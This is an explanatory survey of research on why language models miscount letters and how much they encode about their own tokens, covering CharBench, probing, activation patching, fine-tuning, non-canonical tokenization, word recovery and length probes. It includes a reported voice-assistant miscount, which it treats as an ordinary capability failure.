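The famous strawberry question is thus an example of the easiest of the four tasks. Questions about position are harder, perhaps partly because positions start at 0, which makes off-by-one errors easy.

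Uzan and Pinter then measured how strongly correct answers correlate with properties of the word and its tokens, on a scale where −1 or 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For counting a letter, the number of tokens in the word hardly mattered, with an average correlation of −0.05 and a correlation of 0.01 for GPT-4o. Word length mattered more (−0.21), and the number of times the letter occurred mattered most (−0.31). Models were more likely to be wrong when the letter occurred more often, which suggests that they have trouble adding.

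*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reached a similar result with eight models and 10,000 words. Errors did not depend on how common the word or its tokens were, but increased with the number of letters in the word, and especially with the number of letters that occurred more than once. This supports one of Yank-Jacobs's doubts about the usual explanation. "Strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens should be familiar however the tokenizer splits it. Unfamiliar tokens therefore cannot be the reason for the error, although the letters in even a very familiar token can be hidden from the model.

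Another possible explanation for the link between errors and high counts is that some models are not counting at all. Most letters occur only once or twice in a short word, so a model that always gave a low number would often be right, and would fail when the count is high. Mistral-7B may be an example. It scored 71.7% on counting a letter, ten points more than Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size, and it had the strongest correlation between errors and high counts (−0.53). The average of 77.3% may therefore overstate how well these models count.

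Tokens matter more for questions about position. GPT-4o found a letter's position less often when the token containing the letter was longer. The length of this token was the best predictor of an error, with correlations of −0.25 for first occurrences and −0.26 for last ones. This agrees with the evidence from probes that embeddings contain more information about which letters are in a token than about their order. The effect is weaker across all seven models. For first occurrences, for example, token length had an average correlation of −0.23, compared with −0.31 for the position of the letter.

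Weak correlations do not rule out tokenization as a cause of the errors, however. The models received every word in CharBench as tokens, so the benchmark compares different ways of splitting words, not tokens with letters. If tokenization hid the letters and made them equally hard to count in every word, the correlations would not show it.

### A correct count that does not reach the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for the step that fails. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence, such as "The number of p's in apple is", and they took the most probable next token as the answer. The model therefore had to do all four steps in a single pass through its layers.

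The test had 10,000 prompts, with 1, 2 and 3 as the correct answer equally often. The models scored close to 33%, about the same as guessing. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" to nearly everything, while LLaMA's answers were spread about evenly over the three numbers. A model that always answers "1" gets a third of these prompts right but would probably do much better on ordinary words, so these scores don't contradict the higher ones on CharBench.

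Datta and colleagues then tested whether the correct count was present in the hidden states. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned weights and picks the count with the highest score. No word appeared in both the training and the test set. They probed three places:

- At single tokens, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B identified the number of occurrences with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers.
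- At the last token of the word, where the model has to combine several tokens, accuracy was still above 80% in most layers of all the models.
- At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%.

The probes also found the correct count in cases where the model gave the wrong one. So the models had spelled, matched and added well enough for a probe to read the count, but some of that information did not reach the answer.

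The probes' 80% accuracy may somewhat overstate how much letter information the models have, because a probe can gain accuracy by detecting a word's length, as Sato and Sasano found with earlier letter probes. Keeping the training and test words separate prevents a probe from relying on memorised words, but not from using length. Length alone probably could not produce 80% accuracy, however.

The next question was where in the network the wrong answer takes over. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that takes the hidden state from an earlier layer and turns it into next-token probabilities, as if the network ended there. At each layer, they measured the gap between the answer the model eventually gave and the correct one:

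Δₚ = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

The paper averaged this over about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. The gap widened most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer added 4 percentage points, then the final layer's attention part added about 9 and its feed-forward part about 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final layer's feed-forward part added 7.5 points and the other components almost nothing. The paper concludes that these components form a "negative circuit" that suppresses a correct count the model has already computed.

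The logit lens result is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap must be positive at the final layer, so it has to open at some layer. A model that defaulted to "1" in its last layers because it had no usable count would show a similar pattern.

A better test of cause and effect is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one run of the network into another. Datta and colleagues paired a clean prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", with a corrupted one, such as "The number of a's in ada is". They measured how strongly the model preferred the clean prompt's correct answer, "1", by taking that token's raw score minus the average score of the two leading wrong answers. Call this preference Δ. They then ran the corrupted prompt again, replaced one component's output with its output from the clean run, and calculated how much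 of the preference returned:

restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Suppose Δ is 2 for the clean prompt and −1 for the corrupted one. If patching a component raises Δ from −1 to 0.5, it restores 1.5 of the 3 points, or half. A negative fraction means the component's clean output pushed the model away from the correct answer.

Patching showed that, from the middle layers onwards, information moves from the word and the letter to later positions. No attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer's attention part) specialised in carrying it, and effects of less than 5% were scattered over many layers. The evidence for suppression came mainly from one attention head near the end of Qwen2.5-3B, which had a restoration of about −10 to −15%. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that patching identifies suppression less precisely than the logit lens does.

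The logit lens sample contained only wrong answers, whereas patching required clean prompts on which the model already leaned towards the correct count. So patching did not directly test what happens when the model fails. The experiments give good evidence that these models encode more about the count than they use, but only suggestive evidence that late layers actively suppress that information.

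Versions with conversational training did little better, at around 40%, and mostly alternated between "1" and "2". The larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same patterns as the smaller ones. Datta and colleagues conclude that the failure is structural and that scale does not fix it, but that is a lot to infer from models of at most 9 billion parameters. On CharBench, GPT-4o also had to answer without written reasoning, yet it counted letters correctly 89.5% of the time, which is hard to explain by low guesses alone.

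### What improves the count

Spelling a word out helps a model count its letters, just as it helps with editing. Once the model has written "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", it no longer has to recover the spelling and count the letters in the same pass.

Writing a running count helps with adding. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the design of Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps in a single pass, but counting one by one takes more steps as the number of items grows. When a model writes "3" after the third match, that token becomes part of its input, and the next pass can continue from there. Zhang and colleagues think that models as large as GPT-4 have enough layers to count to ten without writing a running count. If so, "strawberry" is short enough to count in one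 pass, and step-by-step reasoning probably helps with such words mainly by spelling them out.

A running count does not help if the model gets the letters wrong at each step. When GPT-4o mini counted the a's in plain strings of 20 to 30 letters, its accuracy was 15.1% when it answered immediately and 9.1% when it kept a running count. When each letter was its own token, keeping a running count raised accuracy from 15.8% to 81.6%.

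A model that can run code can avoid the problem almost entirely by writing a line such as `"strawberry".count("r")`. The program works on characters instead of tokens, so it counts the letters exactly. The model still has to copy the word correctly, and it may not use the tool at all because the question looks easy.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, can improve even immediate answers. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% wrong. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers for 7,790 other words and repeated the test. They did the same for the letters a and m. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

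| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's are in each token, which could explain the improvement on r but not on m. The r examples contained no counts of m, yet training on them cut errors on m from 11.77% to 1.60%. GPT-4o must already have had most of the information it needed about which tokens contain an m, and training on r seems to have taught it to use that information. This independently supports Datta and colleagues' main finding in a much larger model. Training on a also helped with r and m, but training on r or m did not help with a, and the paper does not explain why.

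Byte-level models work without a tokenizer and receive text as single bytes. In English one letter is one byte, so they never have to work out a word's spelling from tokens. This is why they do so well at inserting letters.

Counting also requires adding, which bytes do not make easier. GPT-4o mini scored only 7.9% on long strings of separated letters, even though every letter was visible. A model trained on bytes from the start might learn to count better, but Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which Transformers trained specifically to count did not generalize to inputs unlike their training data. Accented letters and letters in non-Latin scripts can also take several bytes each, so the number of bytes can differ from the number of letters.

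Reading bytes also takes more computation. GPT-4o needs six predictions to write "The capital of Spain is Madrid", as Conde and colleagues point out, but the sentence has 25 letters, not counting spaces, and a model that wrote one byte at a time would need a prediction for each. The Decoder's *AI keeps failing at basic math because of tokenization* describes MegaByte, a method from Meta that processes text, images and audio as bytes, and reports promising results with small models. The most capable chatbots still use tokens.

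### Frontier models in late 2026

Letter-counting benchmarks such as CharBench cover older models, so the evidence on the newest ones is less direct. The closest is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts, in groups of four closely related questions, cover skills including counting objects, manipulating symbols by rule and simple arithmetic. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam is therefore harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be.

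The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to be right every time across a whole group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

These scores do not measure letter counting separately, but 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The best models can probably count the letters in a typed word nearly every time if they reason first. Images of words are harder. One published question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and models from several companies got it wrong.

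People do not always get the strongest model, or one that reasons before it answers. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, still reported p's in the word "Google". ChatGPT miscounted the n's in the days of the week.

In the year's best-known case, in September, a content creator called Husk posted a video of himself asking ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It said three, but there are four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes what followed. The chatbot told Husk that its underlying model was GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model available. It then spelled the word correctly, "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", but still counted three e's. Husk objected several times, and the chatbot repeated its answer. After about the fifth correct spelling it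 said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it replied that the answer was still three.

An OpenAI employee replied to the post that voice mode was running on an older model called GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6. GPT-Live-1 can pass difficult questions to more powerful models but had not done so in the video. Husk asked why it would not do that when a user keeps asking it to check its answer, and the employee called this a "good point".

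The chatbot had recovered the spelling and said every letter aloud, so the failure came at a later step, and hidden letters cannot explain why it stuck to its answer. Its first answer may have influenced the later ones. Each time it replied, the conversation already contained its claim of three e's, and repeating that claim may have been the most likely continuation. The video shows only what the chatbot said, which is not enough to confirm this.

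Anyone listening could have corrected the letter count from the spelling, but nothing in the conversation showed which model was running. GPT-Live-1 could name itself correctly only if its training or prompt had supplied the name. Its mistaken answer, "GPT-6", may have had some basis if the stronger models that voice mode can call on include GPT-6.

### What a miscount proves about self-knowledge

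A miscount shows that a model could not use a word's letters to answer one question in one setting, not that the letters are missing from the model. Datta and colleagues used probes to find correct counts inside models that had answered incorrectly, and GPT-4o became much better at counting m's after training that never mentioned them. In both cases the models encoded the information but did not use it reliably.

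A miscount is also weak evidence about whether a model knows its own tokenizer. The number of r's in "strawberry" is a fact about English spelling, whereas the word's token boundaries depend on the model. A model can spell the word out and count three r's without knowing that it received the word as three tokens. It can also explain correctly that language models read tokens, because its training data contains many such explanations, and then miscount in the same reply.

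Correct answers are no more conclusive. The strawberry question is so famous that a model may have learned the answer from the web. A model can also get a count right by guessing a low number, which is often correct, or by running a program that counts the letters. Unfamiliar words with several copies of the same letter make a better test, as long as the model has to answer without tools.

Researchers could still use letter counting to test self-knowledge by asking whether a model can predict which words it will miscount. A voice assistant with this ability could pass those questions to a stronger model. The test would also be fairly strict, because Uzan and Pinter found that different models' errors in counting a letter hardly overlap, so a model could not do well just by describing language models in general. To show privileged access, it would have to predict its own errors better than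 another model could from the same record of past answers.

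## Whether a model knows where its tokens begin and end

Different tokenizers split words in different places, so a model that could report its own token boundaries would know something about its specification as well as about English. Researchers have mostly studied this indirectly, by changing the boundaries and observing how the model's answers and hidden states change.

### One word and its possible splits

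The word "cat" with a space in front of it, ␣cat, has four characters and three gaps between them. A split either cuts at a gap or leaves it alone, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 splits:

| Number of tokens | Splits |
|---|---|
| 1 | ␣cat (canonical) |
| 2 | ␣ + cat, ␣c + at, ␣ca + t |
| 3 | ␣ + c + at, ␣ + ca + t, ␣c + a + t |
| 4 | ␣ + c + a + t |

The tokenizer produces only the canonical split. The other seven splits spell the same text, and all are available if the vocabulary contains every piece.

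A text of *n* characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, but vocabularies lack many of the possible pieces. Zheng and colleagues count the splits a vocabulary allows by working backwards from the end of the word. For example, the small vocabulary in Hugging Face's lesson contains seven single letters and the tokens ug, un, hug and pun. It allows one split of "s", one of "gs", two of "ugs" (u + g + s and ug + s) and three of "hugs" (h followed by either split of "ugs", and hug + s). The canonical split of "hugs" is hug + s. Longer texts have far more splits, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds for "Hello, world".

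Vieira and colleagues also give a simple test for whether a token sequence *δ* is canonical. If *κ* turns tokens into text and *τ* is the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, then *δ* is canonical when

*τ*(*κ*(*δ*)) = *δ*

A sequence of tokens is canonical if joining them into text and running the tokenizer again gives the same tokens. With GPT-2's tokenizer, th + e (numbers 400 and 68) comes back as the single token "the" (1169), so th + e is not canonical. Likewise, Th + ing comes back as T + hing.

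The canonical split is often not the one a reader would guess. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of Mistral, an open model, splits "genders" into g + enders and "hollywood" into hol + ly + wood, but keeps "Hollywood" whole. A model relying only on English grammar would probably split "genders" into gender + s.

### Producing the right split without describing it

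The tokenizer processes every training document, so the training data contain only canonical splits. In GPT-2's training data, the token Th is never followed directly by the token ing, so GPT-2 learned to give ing a very low probability after Th. With byte-pair encoding, a canonical sequence stays canonical as long as each new token forms a canonical pair with the one before it, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. To write canonical text, a model therefore only has to learn which tokens can be neighbours, and next-token prediction trains it to do this.

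Training rewards a model for using its tokenizer's splits in every sentence, but almost never for describing them. The model would learn to write "Thing consists of T and hing" from text that contains such statements, but most text about tokenizers is about other models.

Knowledge of the tokenizer that exists only as a habit of prediction can also cause errors. Suppose a user wants the word "Thing" but the prompt stops after "Th". The tokenizer turns those letters into the token "Th". In training, "ing" never follows that token, so the model gives the obvious completion a low probability. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the partial token problem, which arises when a prompt ends where the tokenizer would not normally split the text. They found that it is common in languages where spaces do not reliably separate words, and that it makes continuations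 significantly worse. They conclude that models learn the tokenizer along with the language.

Models also produce non-canonical splits, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Chatzi and colleagues had two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, write German in four kinds of task, and between 5% and 29% of the outputs contained a non-canonical split. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a Brazilian river twice in identical words, once with 26 tokens and once with 28. Zheng and colleagues had found that models answer consistently in canonical tokens, but most of their benchmarks were in English.

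When GPT-4o mini wrote a German word in a non-canonical split, it used the same split for every later occurrence of the word in 88% of cases. It went back to the canonical split in 10% and mixed the two in 2%. The text of the word was the same either way, so the model's later output must depend on the tokens it had written. But the model could copy those tokens without representing the split as a fact it could state.

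*Say Anything but This* (2026) describes a related error in a task where models had to replace words. Sometimes a model's output had different tokens from the input but the same text, for example because a token boundary had moved. The paper calls these changes "phantom edits" and argues that they can cause a model to treat an unchanged word as a new one. The model may instead have failed to replace the word and happened to split it into tokens in an unusual way.

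### How well models read unfamiliar splits

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of non-canonical input. They gave three open models 20 benchmarks, including science questions, school mathematics and general knowledge. They split the text of each prompt in three ways: into canonical tokens, into random smaller pieces of those tokens, and into single characters. The random method gave every possible split of a token the same chance. With the small vocabulary above, "hug" has three splits, two of which start with h. The program therefore starts with h two thirds of the time and then chooses equally between u + g and ug, which gives each split a probability of one third.

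The table gives the average share of its normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits (%) | Single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These averages combine very different results. When the text was split into single characters, Qwen's score on a set of easy science questions fell only from 94.4% to 90.8%, but OLMo's fell from 85.4% to 36.4%. Models that did better on ordinary text generally lost less, and finer splits generally lowered scores more. All three models lost less when they wrote short answers than when they had to pick an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because a model writing an answer soon has some canonically tokenized text of its own to continue from.

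The random splits were also easier than they might have been, because they only added cuts inside canonical tokens and kept every original boundary. A split that moved a boundary, such as Th + ing instead of T + hing, would be a different test.

Unusual splits improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct counted letters correctly in 66.5% of words with canonical tokens and in 73.5% of words split into single letters. Its accuracy at matching code to a description rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0. Grouping them from the right, as 1 + 000 + 000, raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%.

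Splitting words into single letters can also make models worse at tasks about letters. Llama's score on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing, fell from 68.0% to 52.7%, and the other two models also did worse. CUTE includes tasks on whole words, which are probably harder when every word is split.

The arithmetic result shows that a split can strongly affect a model's answers. Pawar and colleagues looked for this effect in ordinary text with canonical tokenization, across seven tasks and four models. They computed a penalty for broken words that took into account how unexpected the pieces were in context. Inputs that models got wrong had significantly higher penalties in 17 of the 28 combinations of task and model. Pawar and colleagues describe tokenization as a weak cause of errors, but their method establishes only a correlation.

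### Mistaking a split for a misspelling

A model can correctly read a word split into unfamiliar tokens and still misjudge which splits are unusual. Zheng and colleagues tested these two abilities separately, using 500 common words and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with conversational training and one without.

In the first test, the model had to repeat a word it received as single-letter tokens, correcting any typos. The base version got 90.8% right and the conversational version 92.0%, so both could usually identify the word. In the second test, the model had to choose the misspelled one of two options. One option might be "farmer", spelled correctly but split into single-letter tokens, and the other "farme", in canonical tokens. The base version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the conversational version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

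The training data may explain this. In canonically tokenized text, an ordinary word is usually one or two tokens, and a typo splits it into smaller ones, as when "␣signatyure" becomes sign + at + y + ure, so small tokens are a good sign of a misspelling. If a model is trained only on such text, the data contain no correctly spelled words split in unusual ways, so training doesn't push the model to distinguish them from misspelled ones.

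The second test is not conclusive alone, because a model that was bad at spotting misspellings of any kind would also score about 50%. The explanation is more convincing because base models continue such text with misspellings of their own. Zheng and colleagues also studied why conversational training prevents this. They trained a small Llama model on instructions and answers, then measured the share of its words that were on a list of common English words. It was 79% with the usual markers between the user's turn and the answer, and 7% without them. With the markers, the model apparently treats the odd text as someone else's and starts its answer afresh.

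If this explanation is right, the models detect something odd about a word that has been split unusually, but attribute it to the spelling. A model that was reliably aware of its token boundaries would easily distinguish "farmer" with unusual splits from "farme", which is missing a letter.

### How hidden states rebuild whole words

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues propose that models can understand single-letter input because the network first reassembles the letters into the tokens it would normally have received. They call this word recovery.

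To detect it, they took the hidden state at each letter and compared it with every row of the model's embedding table. If the input is "natural gas" in single letters, a hidden state somewhere in the text might closely match the embedding of the whole token "natural". They counted a token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. With *T* for the set of different canonical tokens in the text and *P* for the set of all these matches at a given layer, the recovery score is

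*R* = |*T* ∩ *P*| / |*T*|

A match can come from the wrong part of the text, but the main conclusions did not change when the analysis was repeated using only matches from each token's own letters.

The table gives results for one of the four benchmarks, the same set of easy science questions. The recovery score is the highest reached in any layer.

| Model | Accuracy, canonical (%) | Accuracy, single letters (%) | Recovery score (%) |
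|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8 | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6 | 93.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6 | 52.8 | 69.9 |

Token recovery scores ranged from 51.1% to 96.8% across the four benchmarks. A higher score did not always go with a smaller loss of accuracy. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama on every benchmark but lost far less accuracy. Timing may explain part of this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, stronger recovery in the early layers went with smaller losses, and larger models had both.

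A recovered word could be a by-product that the network never uses, so Yang and colleagues removed it. Each token has an output list *w*, which they treated as the direction in the hidden state that represents the word. At the positions of the word's letters, they changed each hidden state *h* to

*h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

If *w* has length 1, this removes the component of *h* along *w* and leaves the rest. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from an early layer onwards, but barely changed when they started in a late layer. They conclude that the network depends on the recovered words and has finished using them by the later layers. But starting earlier also alters more layers, which could account for some of the difference.

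A second experiment tested where the recovered words come from. The researchers blocked attention between letters of the same canonical token, so the l in "natural" could not receive information from the n or the t. Blocking it in only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. The early layers must therefore combine the letters of a token, even though nothing in the input marks which letters belong together.

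Networks do something similar with larger pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) split single-token words in two, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In 93.2% of cases, the original word could be read from the hidden state at the last piece in at least one layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) located most of this process in the second of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. The attention part brings in information about the first piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece. All twelve models tested had the same two stages, though some spread them over up to ten layers.

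A model can fail to recognize a word that has been split into separate tokens, depending on where the split falls. Llama-2-7B predicts almost the same continuations after ad + vanced as after the single token "advanced". After advance + d, its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as though the d had begun the word "draft" or "diet". A probe on an early layer ranked a successful split above a failed one about 94% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain information about how well the model has handled a split, but Busigin and Pinter did not test whether the model can report it.

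Rebuilding words helps a model understand text but may make it harder to report token boundaries. If the network turns both ad + vanced and "advanced" into nearly the same hidden state, later layers have less information about which one it received. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found direct signs of this loss. Probes trained to identify the preceding tokens from a hidden state did worse at the last token of a multi-token word than at other tokens. But the information remains elsewhere in the network, because each token has its own position, which attention can still reach. GPT-4o mini repeatedly used its own unusual splits, which suggests that models do use this information.

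### Asking the model directly

A user could ask a model, "How does your tokenizer split this word?" To answer correctly from its own input, the model would need to identify the separate tokens it received, write out the text of each one and mark the boundaries between them. It could write the text by spelling each token, which models with about 7 billion parameters do with very mixed success. It could also copy each token whole and write a separator after it, which would not require knowing the letters.

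The correct answer also depends on how the user types the question. With a GPT-style tokenizer, "signature" is one token after a space but two after a quotation mark. A model that answers "one token" could therefore be wrong when the question puts the word in quotation marks, even though the answer is right for the word after a space.

A model can give the correct token boundaries without any access to its own tokens. The answer may come from documentation, since several companies publish their vocabularies and many web pages explain that "strawberry" becomes str + aw + berry. The model could also have memorized the merge rules and apply them step by step, or guess from prefixes and endings.

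No published experiment seems to have asked models how their input was split into tokens and checked their answers against the actual tokens. The closest is an informal trial. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, reports that several models were asked how many tokens a sentence contained and gave plausible answers that were correct only by chance. The post argues that the models probably do know the number, but that training teaches them to repeat what texts say about language models instead of reporting what they observe. A commenter doubted this and asked what part of training would reward exact counting. Wrong counts are consistent with both views, and a model could give the right count without knowing where the boundaries are.

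A better test would use an open model, because researchers can then choose its input tokens directly. They would put the same word into the same question in different splits and ask the model to list the pieces, without tools. For "advanced", the result to look at is the difference

*D* = P(answers "ad + vanced" | receives ad + vanced) − P(answers "ad + vanced" | receives advance + d)

A model that recalls a published vocabulary gives the same answer for both splits, so *D* is zero. A model that reads the boundaries from its own input has a *D* close to 1. The visible text is identical, so an observer who saw only the text could only guess which split the model had received. A clearly positive *D* over many words would therefore be evidence of privileged access. The researchers should also check that the model can write the pieces when told where to cut, since otherwise a failure could be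 due to poor spelling.

If *D* were zero, researchers could train the model on correct reports for some words and test it on others. Improvement on the new words would suggest that the model already had the information and only lacked practice in stating it. If training did not help, researchers could probe the hidden states where the answer begins to see whether the token boundaries could still be read from them.

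Researchers usually cannot choose a commercial model's tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic disclose the number of output tokens but not the tokens themselves. A change of tokenizer allows a weaker test. Willison reports that, as far as he can tell, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change its tokenizer. If the model gave the number of tokens a word had under the old tokenizer, that would suggest recall. A correct number under the new tokenizer would be harder to interpret, because the developer could have included the new splits in the model's training.

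## What a model's internal states encode about length

A model that cannot report where its tokens begin and end could still encode how many it has processed, and perhaps how many it is about to generate. Researchers can count both exactly, so length is one of the easier facts to look for in hidden states.

### How a transformer can know its position

By itself, attention treats the tokens in a text as an unordered collection, so developers usually add a position signal. GPT-3 uses an absolute signal, in which the network learns a list of numbers for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. A relative signal instead changes how strongly one token attends to another according to the distance between them. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance. Most current models, including gpt-oss-120b, use a relative scheme.

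An absolute signal gives the network each token's position. A relative signal gives only the distances between tokens, so the network must infer how much text it has read. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can do this with no position signal. The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters without one, and the largest predicted text almost as well as an otherwise identical model with an absolute signal like GPT-3's. They then used a probe to predict each token's position (0 to 1,023) from its hidden state. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as it was on the model with the absolute signal.

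The likely explanation is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of tokens it can attend to gives its position. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly. The first token gets half of the attention at the second position and a hundredth at the hundredth, so a network that can recognise the first token can infer the position from that share. The shares at positions 900 and 901 barely differ, which would fit the finding that the probe was most accurate near the start. Haviv and colleagues also trained a model without a position signal whose tokens attend in both directions. This method of inferring position can't work in such a model, and the model failed to learn. A later paper, *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), attributes the effect more specifically to the similarity of nearby embeddings.

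Haviv and colleagues argue that their model also uses this information, because its predictions became far worse when they shuffled the preceding tokens. But shuffling also scrambles the sentences, so the result shows that the model depends on word order without establishing that it uses a count of the tokens so far.

### Counting characters to break a line

There is much better evidence that a model uses a count of characters. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model predicts such text better if it can tell when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, does this. In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42 so far. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and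 full stop, so the model should start a new line.

The computation begins with the embeddings, which encode each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of four and correcting for longer or shorter tokens. Heads in the next layer make the estimate more precise. The resulting counts lie along a twisting curve in six dimensions of the hidden state. If the network instead used a single value that grew with the count, it would need very large values to distinguish 150 counts.

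The network obtains the line width by counting the characters between earlier line breaks, and represents it on a curve similar to the one for the current line's character count. To compare the two, an attention head rotates one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them. Late in the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word does not fit.

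Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the count. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. They then replaced the count in the aluminum prompt with a different one. If *a* is the hidden state and *μ*ₙ is the average hidden state at a count of *n*, the altered state for a new count *c* is

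*a*′ = *a* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*_c

This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they restricted the change to the six dimensions.

They also used the mechanism to mislead the model. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" can mark where to start counting, and some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". Inserting it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. "@@" also misled the model when they asked it to compare the lengths of two lines, so its answers to direct questions seem to draw on the same count.

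The model can therefore use the character count, which it learned to track because doing so helps it predict text. This does not seem to require a large model. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found line breaking to be one of the main skills of a model with 70 million parameters, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well open models do it. Although line width is a property of the text rather than the model, a model has to learn the length of each token in its own vocabulary to count characters from tokens.

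### How much text is still to come

The length of the text still to come is harder to know, because the model hasn't written it yet. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on making models follow length instructions, probed for past and future length separately. At the last token of an answer, probes could read the length so far from the second layer onwards. At the first token, they could read the final length mainly from around the tenth layer, so predicting length seems to take more computation than tracking it.

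Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, made the most careful measurements of such forecasts. A model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token. If that token comes at position *T*, the number of tokens left after position *t* is

*r*ₜ = *T* − *t*

and the probe's estimate is

*r̂*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

Here *h*ₜ joins the hidden states of all layers at position *t* into one vector, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the squared error. A probe this simple cannot do much computation, so the length information must already be in the hidden states in an accessible form. A second probe of the same kind uses only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt to predict the total length *T* before the model has written anything.

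They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. In two of these, the model had to count up or down between 0 and a given number, which fixes the length of the answer. The other five contain ordinary questions, from trivia to competition mathematics. The baseline always guessed the dataset's median length, which is the best possible constant guess. On the ordinary questions, the prompt probe's average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. For Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the baseline.

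Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the random choice of tokens can give answers of different lengths to the same question. When Llama answered each GSM8K question ten times, the lengths differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens on average, not far below the error of 42.

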